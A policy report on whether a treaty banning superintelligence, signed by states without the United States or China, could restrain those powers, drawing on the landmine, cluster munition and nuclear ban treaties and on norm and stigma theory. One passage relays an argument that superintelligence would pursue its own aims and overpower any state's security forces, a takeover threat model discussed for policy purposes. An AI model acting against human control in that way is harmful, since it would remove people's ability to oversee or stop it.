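# Stigma-Based Treaties and a Superintelligence Ban Without the United States or China

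## Treaties made without the major powers, and the proposal to ban superintelligence

An arms control treaty binds only the states that join it, so governments have usually tried to bring the main holders of a weapon into the talks. In the last thirty years, large groups of states have instead written three complete bans that the United States, Russia and China did not join. These covered antipersonnel landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017.

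A stigma-based treaty bans something outright. It relies more on disgrace than on inspection or force, in the hope of restraining non-parties, the states that have not joined the treaty and have no duties under it.

Some campaigners and politicians now want an international ban on superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in practically all domains. The companies nearest to building it are American and Chinese, and neither country's government has agreed to such a ban. The weapons treaties suggest that other states could ban it first.

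### Leaving the consensus forum

The campaign against landmines began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Its members negotiate limits on particular weapons by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. When they reviewed their landmine rules in the mid-1990s, they agreed on an amended protocol that fell far short of a ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). The United States, France and Britain preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament. Every member had a veto there too, according to *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026).

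Canada got past this by changing who took part and how they decided. In October 1996 it brought 75 states to Ottawa, but only those that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent talks on a ban were admitted as participants. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Only states that signed another declaration, committing them to finish that year, could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo, and others could only observe. Substantive changes to the draft needed a two-thirds majority. The delegates never had to use that rule, but any government hoping to weaken the text knew it could not block the rest alone. They adopted the treaty in September 1997, and 121 states signed it that December.

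Campaigners did much of the work toward a landmine ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, was the first to call for an international ban. According to Kamnerdrat, its members published their own studies of whether mines were useful in battle; until then, armed forces had controlled the data on this. Field reports from Cambodia showed that most of the victims were civilians. Campaigners also commented on drafts as the diplomats wrote them. In France, the charity Handicap International stirred up enough public anger that the government switched its support from the Conference on Disarmament to the Ottawa talks.

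Norway copied the method for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many bomblets over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. At a 2006 conference, the CCW's members failed to agree even to negotiate about these weapons, and on the last day Norway announced a separate process. It too had a declaration to endorse, a deadline and a two-thirds rule. In May 2008, 15 months after the first meeting, 107 states adopted a convention in Dublin.

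States instead negotiated the nuclear ban through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2016, 123 states voted to convene a negotiating conference. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the delegates who attended mostly agreed on the aim, so they needed only about four weeks of formal sessions in 2017. The Netherlands contested the final text and cast the only vote against it, which would have been enough to block the treaty under a consensus rule. One other state abstained.

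Human Rights Watch took part in the landmine campaign and wrote its study to recommend the same method for autonomous weapons, so it has reason to stress the advantages. The method does have the advantage of producing a stricter text when objectors are absent or outvoted. The United States did negotiate in Oslo, where it proposed a geographic exception and looser definitions. Campaigners lobbied successfully against both, and the United States did not join the resulting ban. The method lets willing states write a strong treaty quickly, partly by giving up on the states whose conduct matters most.

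### What the treaties ban and who belongs

The Mine Ban Treaty has the most members of the three, but it has recently lost some. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly survey, counted 166 members and 31 non-members. Since then Lebanon has joined, while Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left, which leaves 162 members (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The five states that left are all on or near Russia's border and cited regional security. Russia never joined, and its forces have used mines widely in Ukraine. Ukraine, which is a member, has told the UN that it is suspending the treaty, which the treaty's terms do not allow.

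Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so, as Mines Action Canada notes. Vanuatu joined that September. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), formerly Handicap International, counts 112 full members of the convention and 12 states that have signed but not yet ratified it.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has fewer members. *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (allAfrica, 2026), a UN News report, gives 75 full members and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries. Neither the nuclear powers nor the countries under American nuclear protection have joined. *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (Democracy Now!, 2026) lists NATO's members, South Korea, Australia and Japan among the absent. The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on December 4, 2026 with a call on all non-parties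 to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026).

| Treaty | What members may not do | In force | Full members, late 2026 | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or help others to. Members must destroy stocks within 4 years and clear mined land within 10. | March 1999 | 162 | United States, Russia, China |
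| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Use, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or help others to. Members must destroy stocks within 8 years and clear land within 10. | August 2010 | 112 | United States, Russia, China |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons | 2021 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states: United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |

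Many states that joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties owned the weapons and destroyed them. By 2022, according to Human Rights Watch, members of the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and members of the cluster munitions convention had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks. Those treaties would have done some good even if they had not stigmatized the weapons among non-members. No member of the nuclear treaty had warheads when it joined, so that treaty can reduce arsenals only by influencing states outside it. A superintelligence ban among states that do not build advanced AI would, at first, also depend on influencing non-members.

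### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models. Chinese companies are some months behind, but they make the best models that anyone can download and run. Developer states are those whose companies build frontier AI, in practice mainly the United States and China. A non-developer state has no frontier AI developer, whatever its role in the supply chain.

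The Netherlands is a non-developer state, but the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced AI chips. Taiwan has no frontier developer either, but nearly all of those chips are made there by TSMC. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. This report counts Britain as a non-developer state, though a British ban would affect more frontier research than a ban in Portugal.

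Superintelligence does not yet exist, and its definition is looser than that of any weapon in the table. An inspector can say whether a treaty covers a particular mine, but there is no agreed test for when a frontier system has become superintelligent, and the same companies, chips and methods lead to both frontier systems and superintelligence. A treaty would have to set its limit below superintelligence, perhaps at an amount of computing power or a set of abilities, and any such limit would also cover some systems that states want to keep.

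The best-known call for a ban is a public statement organized in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The weapons treaties have no such conditions for lifting their bans. The signatories had very different politics and included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement is not binding, but it shows that the idea has respectable backers, which the landmine campaign also needed before governments took it up.

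Andrea Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) turned the demand into a treaty outline. Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. The paper argues that superintelligence would be an agent with its own aims, able to overpower any state's security forces, and so unlike a weapon that somebody holds. Developers grow today's systems from data without understanding how they work inside, and research on controlling these systems is falling behind their abilities. Even if one laboratory solved the control problem, another could go ahead without the solution. Miotti therefore concludes that only an international prohibition would be enough.

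Miotti thinks states could enforce a ban on superintelligence because frontier AI needs a large and visible industry. There are few chip makers, and the largest data centers draw as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Members of the treaty would prevent development at home and respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Miotti warns that enforcement may stop working within a few years, as better algorithms and smaller hardware reduce the resources a developer needs. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti again urged governments to act before another warning.

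Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then lead other countries into an agreement that rests on verification and pressure, so his plan is not a stigma-based treaty. A separate draft agreement gives the leading role to the United States and China. If either plan succeeded, the countries developing the technology would be members from the start, and nobody would need to shame them. The stigma-based model used in weapons treaties becomes relevant if these plans fail or take too long. The politicians who might try it include the more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who, by Miotti's count, have warned of the danger of extinction and called for binding limits, up to a ban.

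As of December 2026 no treaty bans superintelligence, with or without the developer states.

### The question, and what would count as success

If a group of non-developer states signed a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, and the United States and China refused to join, would the treaty make anyone in those two countries less likely to build superintelligence, or delay them?

The treaty would not directly stop any training run. None of its members' companies is about to build superintelligence, and American and Chinese companies would continue as before. A member could bar those companies from using its data centers to train superintelligence, but they could train it at home. Any effect on them would therefore have to be indirect, and could plausibly come through a norm, through investment, or through the United States or China joining later.

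A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct, and it can influence states that never accepted it in law. For the ban to succeed as a norm, a government or company in a developer state would have to give up, delay or limit work towards superintelligence because the norm had made that work shameful or against its interests. It would not be enough for members to pass resolutions and make speeches, or for a company to stop using the word "superintelligence" while continuing the research. A public promise by the US or Chinese government would count as some success, because others could hold the government to it, but less than a change in what the country's laboratories do.

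Pressure on investors would work only if it reduced frontier developers' funding, or made it more expensive, by enough to slow them down. If a pension fund in a member state sold its shares in an AI company and another buyer took them at the same price, the sale would satisfy the fund's ethical concerns without reducing the company's budget.

Later entry means that a major power joins the treaty, or adopts its rules without signing it, after other countries have made it. An American law with the same prohibition would count, as would an agreement between the United States and China on the same terms, provided the earlier treaty helped bring it about. The treaty might do this by supplying a text, a definition or trained inspectors, or by shifting opinion in Washington. If the two governments reached their own agreement after an accident and took nothing from the treaty, that would not count.

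Time limits all three. The Mine Ban Treaty took 29 months from the first Ottawa meeting to enter into force, and the cluster munitions convention took 42 months from the first Oslo meeting. Both were fast for treaties, and any effect on states that had not joined took years longer. A norm that changed laboratories' conduct only after one of them had built superintelligence would be too late to prevent it.

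How well the weapons model carries over to AI is a separate question from whether the ban would succeed, so it needs its own scale. A mechanism transfers in full if every condition it depended on in the weapons cases also holds for AI, so its effect should be about as strong. It transfers in part if only some of those conditions hold, and its effect would be weaker or would need help that the weapons treaties did without, such as trade restrictions. It does not transfer if an essential condition is missing and the treaty's members cannot supply it.

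Even if a mechanism from the weapons treaties worked as well for superintelligence, the ban could still fail, because those treaties have changed the behavior of non-parties to very different degrees. If a superintelligence ban worked as well as the nuclear ban, developers would be in the position of the nuclear-armed states today, which remain outside the treaty and still have the weapons it forbids.

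## How stigma is meant to change the conduct of states that do not sign

A stigma-based treaty changes the conduct of a state that has not joined only if the banned thing becomes so disgraceful that the state's government, or somebody it depends on, would rather do without it. International relations scholars have worked out how this might happen, mostly by studying human rights, the laws of war and the treatment of outcast states.

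### What stigma is

In the 1960s, the sociologist Erving Goffman used "stigma" for an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" because it clashes with what people expect of someone in that position. Goffman was writing about individuals, and *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies the idea to states. The paper uses a four-part division of stigmatization borrowed from later sociologists: people label a difference, they attach a stereotype to the label, they separate "us" from "them", and the labeled party loses status and suffers discrimination.

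For Adler-Nissen, full stigma requires that others treat a country as a lesser member of international society, so disapproval alone is not enough. The Corruption Perceptions Index, for example, ranks countries by how corrupt they seem to be. A poor rank can affect how much development aid a country gets, but Adler-Nissen does not count a label like this as full stigma.

Stigma also differs from legal obligation, because a state can suffer it without breaking any rule that binds it. When the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government in 2000, the other 14 members of the European Union froze bilateral relations with the country. The European Commission declined to cut its working relations unless Austria breached the EU treaties. At a summit in Portugal, the leaders skipped the usual group photograph because several did not want to stand next to the Austrian chancellor.

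Sanctions can accompany stigma, but a government can impose them without persuading others that the target deserves them. The United States has embargoed Cuba since the early 1960s and pressed its allies to do the same. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the embargo by 187 votes to 3. The embargo harmed Cuba materially, but most governments thought the United States was in the wrong.

Adler-Nissen's cases concern the reputation of whole countries. A stigma-based treaty instead attaches disgrace to a thing, and a country that uses it shares in the disgrace. This kind of stigma should be easier to escape. Goffman thought people have more trouble shedding a stigma tied to what they are than one tied to what they do, and a government can stop laying mines much faster than Germany could live down Nazism.

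### Three ways a state can respond

States do not simply give in when others shame them. Adler-Nissen describes three responses and illustrates each with one country.

West Germany accepted the stigma, agreeing with its critics about the Nazi past and seeking their approval. It joined the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and NATO in 1955. After the Cold War, Germany gave up its currency for a European one. Over decades, this changed its standing so much that in 2007, when Poland's prime minister brought up the war dead during an argument about EU voting rights, other governments treated Poland as the offender.

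In 2000, Austria rejected the stigma. Its leaders agreed that European governments should respect democratic values but denied that theirs had failed to. Cuba took pride in being stigmatized, a response Adler-Nissen calls counter-stigmatization. When the American mission in Havana put up Christmas lights in 2004 around a neon "75", the number of dissidents arrested the year before, the Cuban government responded with billboards showing American soldiers torturing Iraqi prisoners. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a thesis on Russia and the West, adds evasion as a fourth response. Under a weapons ban, a state might evade the stigma by redesigning or renaming a weapon so that the label no longer applies.

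Only the German response gives the treaty's members what they want. According to Adler-Nissen, a state's response depends partly on how far it shares the standard behind the criticism and partly on its resources. A poor country recovering from civil war may need foreign approval to rebuild, while very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming. That is a bad sign for any plan to shame the United States or China. But Adler-Nissen chose the three countries because they roughly fit the three types, so her cases cannot show how often shaming fails, either in general or against great powers.

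### How a norm spreads

Before anyone can shame a state for breaking a norm, enough others have to hold it. The standard account of how this happens, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), divides the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, a "cascade" in which many states adopt the norm quickly, and internalization, when people stop arguing about it.

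In the first stage, committed people try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. He was largely responsible for the rule that armies must spare medical staff and the wounded. Such people need an organization to work through and a way of describing the problem that wins support. Campaigners against female circumcision had little success until they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

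Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the landmine campaign in the late 1990s, found that campaigners worked in a similar way. They used graphic pictures of injuries to mobilize support. They also tied mines to older rules of war, a technique Price calls grafting; he had earlier argued that the ban on chemical weapons drew strength from a much older ban on poison. And they demanded that governments defend their mines in public, which shifted the burden of proof onto the users. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) compared campaigns from landmines to nuclear abolition and found that success also required money, strategic partners, room to reframe the issue and considerable uncertainty about what the policy should be. Campaigners therefore have less chance of influencing a government that has already made up its mind.

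Norms begin to spread quickly, or cascade, at a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink think rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 countries, about a third of those then existing, and about 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years. The landmine ban had about 60 supporters in May 1997, roughly a third of all states, and about twice as many signed the treaty that December. A third of today's UN membership is about 65 states. The one-third figure is a rule of thumb from past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink say nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point or how to predict when they will.

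It also matters which states adopt a norm early. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as when South Africa under Nelson Mandela backed the ban and influenced other African governments.

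During the cascade, governments adopt the norm even without much pressure at home. Some want to look legitimate to their own citizens, some want to fit in with other states, and some have leaders who want others to think well of them. In the last stage, the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone considers breaking it. For example, few governments today debate whether women should vote.

The cascade explains why more and more states sign a treaty, but it does less to explain why a state that has refused to sign would change its behavior. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the landmine norm cascaded even though the United States rejected the treaty, and they distinguish a norm's strength from its effect on conduct. The United States kept its mines but continued to explain why it needed them in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take these explanations as evidence that it recognized the norm,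 since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain.

### From the treaty to the state outside it

In his 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower asks whether treaties made without the strongest states are worth having. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, a view had been growing for two decades that strong rules with incomplete membership may be better than weak ones that accommodate everybody. As Bower recounts in an earlier paper, *Authority in the Breach?*, the landmine negotiators calculated that an absolute ban, with no exceptions for particular places or periods, would do enough good to make up for the loss of important members.

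Bower's 2015 article *Norms without the great powers* argues that treaties are part of a wider system of legal and non-legal expectations that puts pressure on both members and non-parties. A strict treaty gives everyone the same clear standard, and people can then ask a non-party why it falls short.

A government that answers its critics may come under pressure to act on what it said, which political scientists call rhetorical entrapment. Suppose a government says that it shares the humanitarian aims of a ban but needs the weapon in one place. Critics can then ask why it keeps stocks for other places, and whether the weapon helps even in that one. The government can stop answering, which looks bad, or bring its conduct closer to its words. If it makes a concession, critics can hold it to that too. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower uses this idea to trace 25 years of American landmine policy.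 Campaigners and members of the American political elite drew officials into a continuing argument about the harm mines do, and in 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow nearly all of the ban. Later administrations have changed the policy more than once.

Entrapment works only on a government that claims to share the ban's aims. If a government says openly that it will use whatever works, critics can't point to a contradiction between its words and its actions. Entrapment also requires people at home who can pressure the government over that contradiction, and in the American case some of them were inside the political establishment. Bower calls landmines a hard case for his theory because the ban had to influence major military powers, but how hard it was also depends on how much those militaries needed mines.

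### Who can pass the pressure on

Particular people in the United States and China, rather than the states themselves, might feel shame or be worse off when others do. These people can affect policy in different ways.

Stigma can change a state's conduct most directly through its leaders. Some care about their image abroad, and Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that criticism of their human rights record led certain leaders to make significant changes. Stigma can also work through voters, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it. Pressure from voters may not be possible in a closed political system. Adler-Nissen observes that in Belarus a small elite decides how to answer foreign criticism.

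Allies that have joined a treaty can make the banned weapons harder for a non-party to use. Members of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties may not help others use these weapons, so a non-party may have to plan joint operations with members as if it did not have the weapons.

Soldiers and engineers carry out state policy, and their professions teach them what decent practice is. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how ecologists persuaded Mediterranean governments to create agencies to clean up the sea and to staff them with like-minded ecologists. Professional training can also block a norm. Many World Bank economists resisted anti-poverty projects because they could not put numbers on the benefits. In AI, researchers could support a norm against superintelligence by refusing to work on it, or hinder the norm by regarding that refusal as unprofessional.

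Firms and lenders can respond to stigma even when their government does not. Environmental campaigners once pressed McDonald's directly about its clamshell sandwich boxes instead of lobbying for a law, and some banks and pension funds have stopped financing companies that make banned weapons. An American AI company with customers, staff and shareholders in member states has more to lose from those states' disapproval than a government laboratory does.

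### The argument in four premises

The case for using this model on superintelligence can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. The non-party's leaders, or people they depend on, care what the treaty's members think of them.
2. The stigma costs the non-party more than the forgone value, which is what it would lose by giving up the banned thing, after counting the best substitute.
3. Other people can recognize the banned act and can find out when somebody commits it.
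4. The norm has time to spread before anyone does what the ban exists to prevent.

If all four are true, the non-party has good reason to abstain even though no law requires it to.

A treaty can help make the third premise true by defining what counts as a violation. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific norms tend to work better than vague ones. They also cite the view that norms spread most easily when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when few steps separate the act from the injury. A doctor can show the public a landmine wound, but campaigners against superintelligence would have to warn of a harm that has not happened, using a chain of reasoning that many engineers dispute.

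Timing caused fewer problems for the weapons campaigns. Armies had laid mines for decades, but a late norm still prevented further casualties. A ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone builds it. Norms seem to spread faster than they used to. The norm against violence toward women went from emergence to cascade in under 20 years, while women's suffrage took more than 80. Even 20 years may be too long, because Miotti warns that states may lose the ability to enforce a ban within a few years.

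### A simple inequality

The second premise is about relative size, and a small formula helps to show what it depends on. Let *S* be the cost of stigma to the non-party, *V* the value of the banned thing to it, and *A* the value of the best substitute. The forgone value is *V* − *A*, and the non-party abstains when

*S* > *V* − *A*

This is an illustration. Nobody can measure these quantities in common units, and the numbers below are invented.

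| Technology | *V* | *A* | Forgone value (*V* − *A*) | *S* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value weapon with a good substitute | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 | Abstains |
| High-value technology with a poor substitute | 100 | 30 | 70 | 5 | Goes ahead |
| The same technology, ten times the stigma | 100 | 30 | 70 | 50 | Goes ahead |
| The same technology, much better substitute | 100 | 97 | 3 | 5 | Abstains |

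In the third row, campaigners fail even with ten times as much stigma. In the fourth, they succeed with the original amount, because even a very valuable technology can be easy to give up once someone has found a substitute that is nearly as good.

The other premises affect the decision by changing *S*. If the non-party expects outsiders to notice a violation only one time in four, a stigma of 5 becomes an expected stigma of 1.25, and the non-party keeps even the low-value weapon. *S* can also change over time. If stigma starts at zero and grows by one unit a year, it passes the forgone value of the low-value weapon after two years and that of the high-value technology after 70.

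*V* is what the government believes a superintelligence is worth, and that belief may be wrong. A government convinced that it could not control a superintelligence might put *V* below zero and abstain even without stigma. Treaty members could therefore also try to lower *V* by persuading people in Washington and Beijing that the danger is real, which would help even if the treaty created no stigma.

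The formula also leaves out the best outcome for a norm, which is that governments internalize it and stop weighing gains against losses. Finnemore and Sikkink describe officials in that position as asking what someone in their role ought to do, whereas in the formula they ask how to get what they want. A taboo that strong would protect against superintelligence however large *V* became, but norms reach that stage only at the end of their life cycle, and a new treaty would start near the beginning.

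### When defiance pays

The first premise assumes that foreign criticism hurts. For some governments it is useful.

Austria's chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, threatened to veto new EU members until the sanctions ended, and his supporters blamed the sanctions on "domestic traitors". Smaller EU countries such as Denmark began to sympathize with Austria. After some months, the 14 governments asked three advisers for a report. The advisers concluded that the measures had offended Austrian voters and strengthened the Freedom Party, and the governments lifted the sanctions that autumn with the party still in office. Schüssel called it "a great triumph". Adler-Nissen suggests that the labeling may have entrenched the far right, noting that two far-right parties held a third of the seats in parliament after the 2008 election. An election eight years later has many other causes, but the advisers had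 already found that the sanctions strengthened the Freedom Party while they were in force.

A 1996 American law that penalized foreign companies for doing business in Cuba gave Fidel Castro material for nationalist speeches and helped make his rule look legitimate. Canada, Mexico and the European Union passed laws forbidding their own citizens to comply with the embargo. Adler-Nissen adds that a state needs some power to turn stigma to its advantage like this. Cuba got that power from the Soviet Union and later from left-wing governments in Latin America, but the United States and China already have it.

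In the inequality, defiance changes the sign of *S*. Suppose a government loses 5 abroad from criticism and gains 6 at home by standing up to it. *S* is then −1, and the government has a reason to keep a weapon even if it has a perfect substitute. More criticism may strengthen that reason if the gain at home grows faster than the loss abroad.

The Austrian case shows that the first premise is too weak. Austria's leaders cared what Europe thought and insisted that they belonged to it. They resisted because they and many of their voters denied that the other governments had any right to judge them. Shaming is unlikely to work without what Adler-Nissen calls "moral resonance", meaning that its targets accept the moral authority of the people doing it. The premise should therefore be that the people who can reward or punish a government accept both the critics' standard and the critics' fitness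 to apply it.

Members of the landmine treaty had some claim to that authority, since many of them had destroyed their own mines. But states that were not about to build superintelligence themselves would be asking the United States and China to give it up. An American president could easily describe that as foreigners trying to hold back American companies, and a Chinese leader could say something similar.

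Critics inside the country are harder to dismiss that way. Finnemore and Sikkink describe domestic campaigners who hold a minority view and use an international norm to strengthen their case. A treaty might give American opponents of superintelligence a text to point to, but it might also let their rivals call them agents of foreign governments. The outcome depends on how many people at home already agree with the opponents, so for the same treaty *S* could be positive in one country and negative in another, or change sign after an election.

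## Military value: landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons compared

The second premise is that a non-party gives up a weapon only if stigma hurts it more than losing the weapon would. Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons provide a rough test, because most armies would find antipersonnel mines the easiest of the three to give up and nuclear weapons the hardest.

The relevant measure of a weapon is its marginal military value, which is how much worse an army would do without it after spending the same money and manpower on the best alternative. An army that has anti-tank mines, artillery and machine guns may hold its line almost as well without antipersonnel mines, even though those mines maim people very reliably. Friesen (1999), a study for Canada's defence department, took this approach and examined how removing antipersonnel mines would affect land operations. A weapon's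 marginal value depends on the enemy, the ground and the stock of other weapons, so it can change within months.

### The Red Cross study

Military experts consulted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in January 1994 agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. Governments made the same claim, mostly without evidence, when they reviewed the CCW's mine rules in 1995. The ICRC could find no systematic military research on the question, so it commissioned its own, published as *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996).

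Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, wrote most of the study, using open sources on 26 conflicts since 1940. In February 1996, officers and former officers from eight countries met in Geneva, added material from their own experience and unanimously agreed on the conclusions. Fifty-five officers from 19 countries had endorsed them by August 1997.

The study found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. They had some tactical value at best, and only under demanding conditions. Border minefields worked only if soldiers watched them constantly and could fire into them, and even then they had not stopped infiltrators. In a traditional field with three mines per meter of front, a person crossing had about a 10 percent chance of stepping on one. Infantry had often accepted that risk and walked through. The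 mines also killed soldiers on the side that laid them and restricted its movements.

Blagden listed substitutes armies already had, including fences, direct fire and better observation. South Africa had guarded a border with sensors linked to fragmentation charges on six-meter poles, and a soldier in an armored post had to confirm each firing. A South African mine-clearance contractor told the ICRC that this system had caused no accidental deaths or civilian casualties. In terms of the inequality, the study argued that *V* was low and *A* nearly as high.

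The ICRC had backed a total ban since February 1994, so it was not neutral. It also chose the officers for the 1996 meeting, who contradicted the group it had consulted two years earlier. Their agreement shows that a soldier could respectably argue against mines, but not how many soldiers did. In 2004 another ten officers, one of them from Ukraine, reviewed the study for the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?* and went further, concluding that no circumstances justified using the mines.

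The study also found that the mines had high value for irregular forces that wanted to harass people indiscriminately or control a population. These forces still use them. Landmine Monitor (2025) recorded use by armed groups in 13 countries.

### What non-parties did with their mines

More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor now lists 12 producers, none of them party to the Mine Ban Treaty, and only four appear to be active: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. The other eight, including China, are not known to be producing mines but have not ruled out doing so. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with the drop in production and a virtual end to transfers between countries. But the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Iran has recently advertised fragmentation mines for export.

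Governments that want to use mines still do. Russia has laid them throughout its war in Ukraine, and Myanmar's army has increased its use of them in the past two years. Iran and North Korea have reportedly mined their borders.

Mines seem to hurt fewer people than in the 1990s. The ICRC study cited an estimate of 2,000 victims a month, or 24,000 a year. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the demining charity Mines Advisory Group, gives 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024. The older number is an estimate and the newer one counts only recorded cases, so the exact size of the fall is unknown. Mine clearance and the end of several wars also contributed to it.

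The United States is the most informative non-party, because its government has debated its mine policy in public for three decades.

| Date | American decision on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Stops exports |
| 2004 | George W. Bush promises to stop using persistent mines, which stay live indefinitely, after 2010, but keeps mines that destroy themselves |
| 2014 | Barack Obama forbids use outside the Korean Peninsula and orders the destruction of stocks not needed there |
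| January 2020 | Donald Trump cancels Obama's limits |
| June 2022 | Joe Biden restores them and promises not to develop, produce or acquire the mines |
| November and December 2024 | Biden sends antipersonnel mines to Ukraine twice |
| December 2025 | Trump's administration rescinds Biden's policy |

Obama made the exception for Korea under pressure from military planners, according to Dawn's *Trump lifts US restrictions on anti-personnel landmines*. He therefore kept the mines only where his officers valued them most. Trump's White House defended the 2020 reversal by saying the limits could put American troops at a severe disadvantage in a war.

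Biden's policy is the best evidence that officials cared what the treaty's members thought. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*, his administration announced it at a treaty meeting in Geneva, where the United States was only an observer, and Germany, Norway, Spain and Switzerland praised it. The official announcement, quoted by Janes, described the change as aligning American policy outside Korea with key provisions of the treaty.

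Twenty-nine months later, Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, explained that Russian infantry were now advancing on foot ahead of their vehicles, and Ukraine needed something to slow them down. Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* notes that he approved a second shipment twelve days after the first, despite widespread criticism at home and abroad. The administration had changed its estimate of the mines' military value because the battlefield had changed, even though the treaty's members still viewed mines as they had before.

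In a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), Secretary Pete Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier" that lets an army hold ground with fewer soldiers and munitions. He ordered a new policy without geographic limits and left the decision to use mines to regional commanders. He kept the rule that American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. These standards are stricter in some respects than the CCW protocol, which binds the United States.

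That could be a remnant of the norm, as Finnemore and Sikkink might argue, since Hegseth still felt he had to explain how his mines would spare civilians. It could also be convenience, since an army that expects to advance has its own reasons to want mines that switch themselves off. The restrictions that survived the change of policy were probably the ones that constrained the military least.

### Cluster munitions in Ukraine

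Cluster munitions are harder to replace than antipersonnel mines. One cluster shell scatters dozens of bomblets, which makes it effective against troops in trenches or guns spread across a field. The main substitute is a larger number of ordinary shells.

In February 2022, when reporters asked about reports of Russian cluster attacks, the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, said they would potentially be a war crime if the reports were true. In July 2023, President Biden approved sending American cluster shells to Ukraine. He called the decision very difficult and said that Ukraine was running out of ammunition and that the United States was low on ordinary shells too. American law restricted exports of cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, so Biden used a presidential waiver. The Pentagon put the shells' failure rate at no more than 2.35 percent.

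The inequality helps to explain the decision, because ordinary shells, the substitute, were in short supply in 2023. In the earlier example of a low-value weapon, *V* was 10, *A* was 8 and *S* was 5, so a government would abstain. If the substitute runs short and *A* falls to 3, the forgone value rises from 2 to 7 and exceeds the stigma, which is still 5.

Stigma still influenced how the United States sent the shells. Ukraine promised in writing to keep them out of cities, not to fire them into Russia and to record where they landed, which may have protected some civilians. Officials repeatedly contrasted the American shells' failure rate with the much higher rate of Russia's. In the House of Representatives, 147 members voted to block the transfers, but 276 voted against. The United States went on to announce at least seven transfers by October 2024.

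Allies that belonged to the convention put little pressure on the United States over its shipments to Ukraine. Britain, Canada and Spain restated their opposition to the weapons but kept working with Washington. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention as foreign minister in 2008, argued in 2023 that his country should not stand in the way of the shipments. Some of the shells reportedly came from American stocks in Germany. The convention forbids members to help anyone use cluster munitions, but these governments cared more about getting ammunition to Ukraine than about defending the norm.

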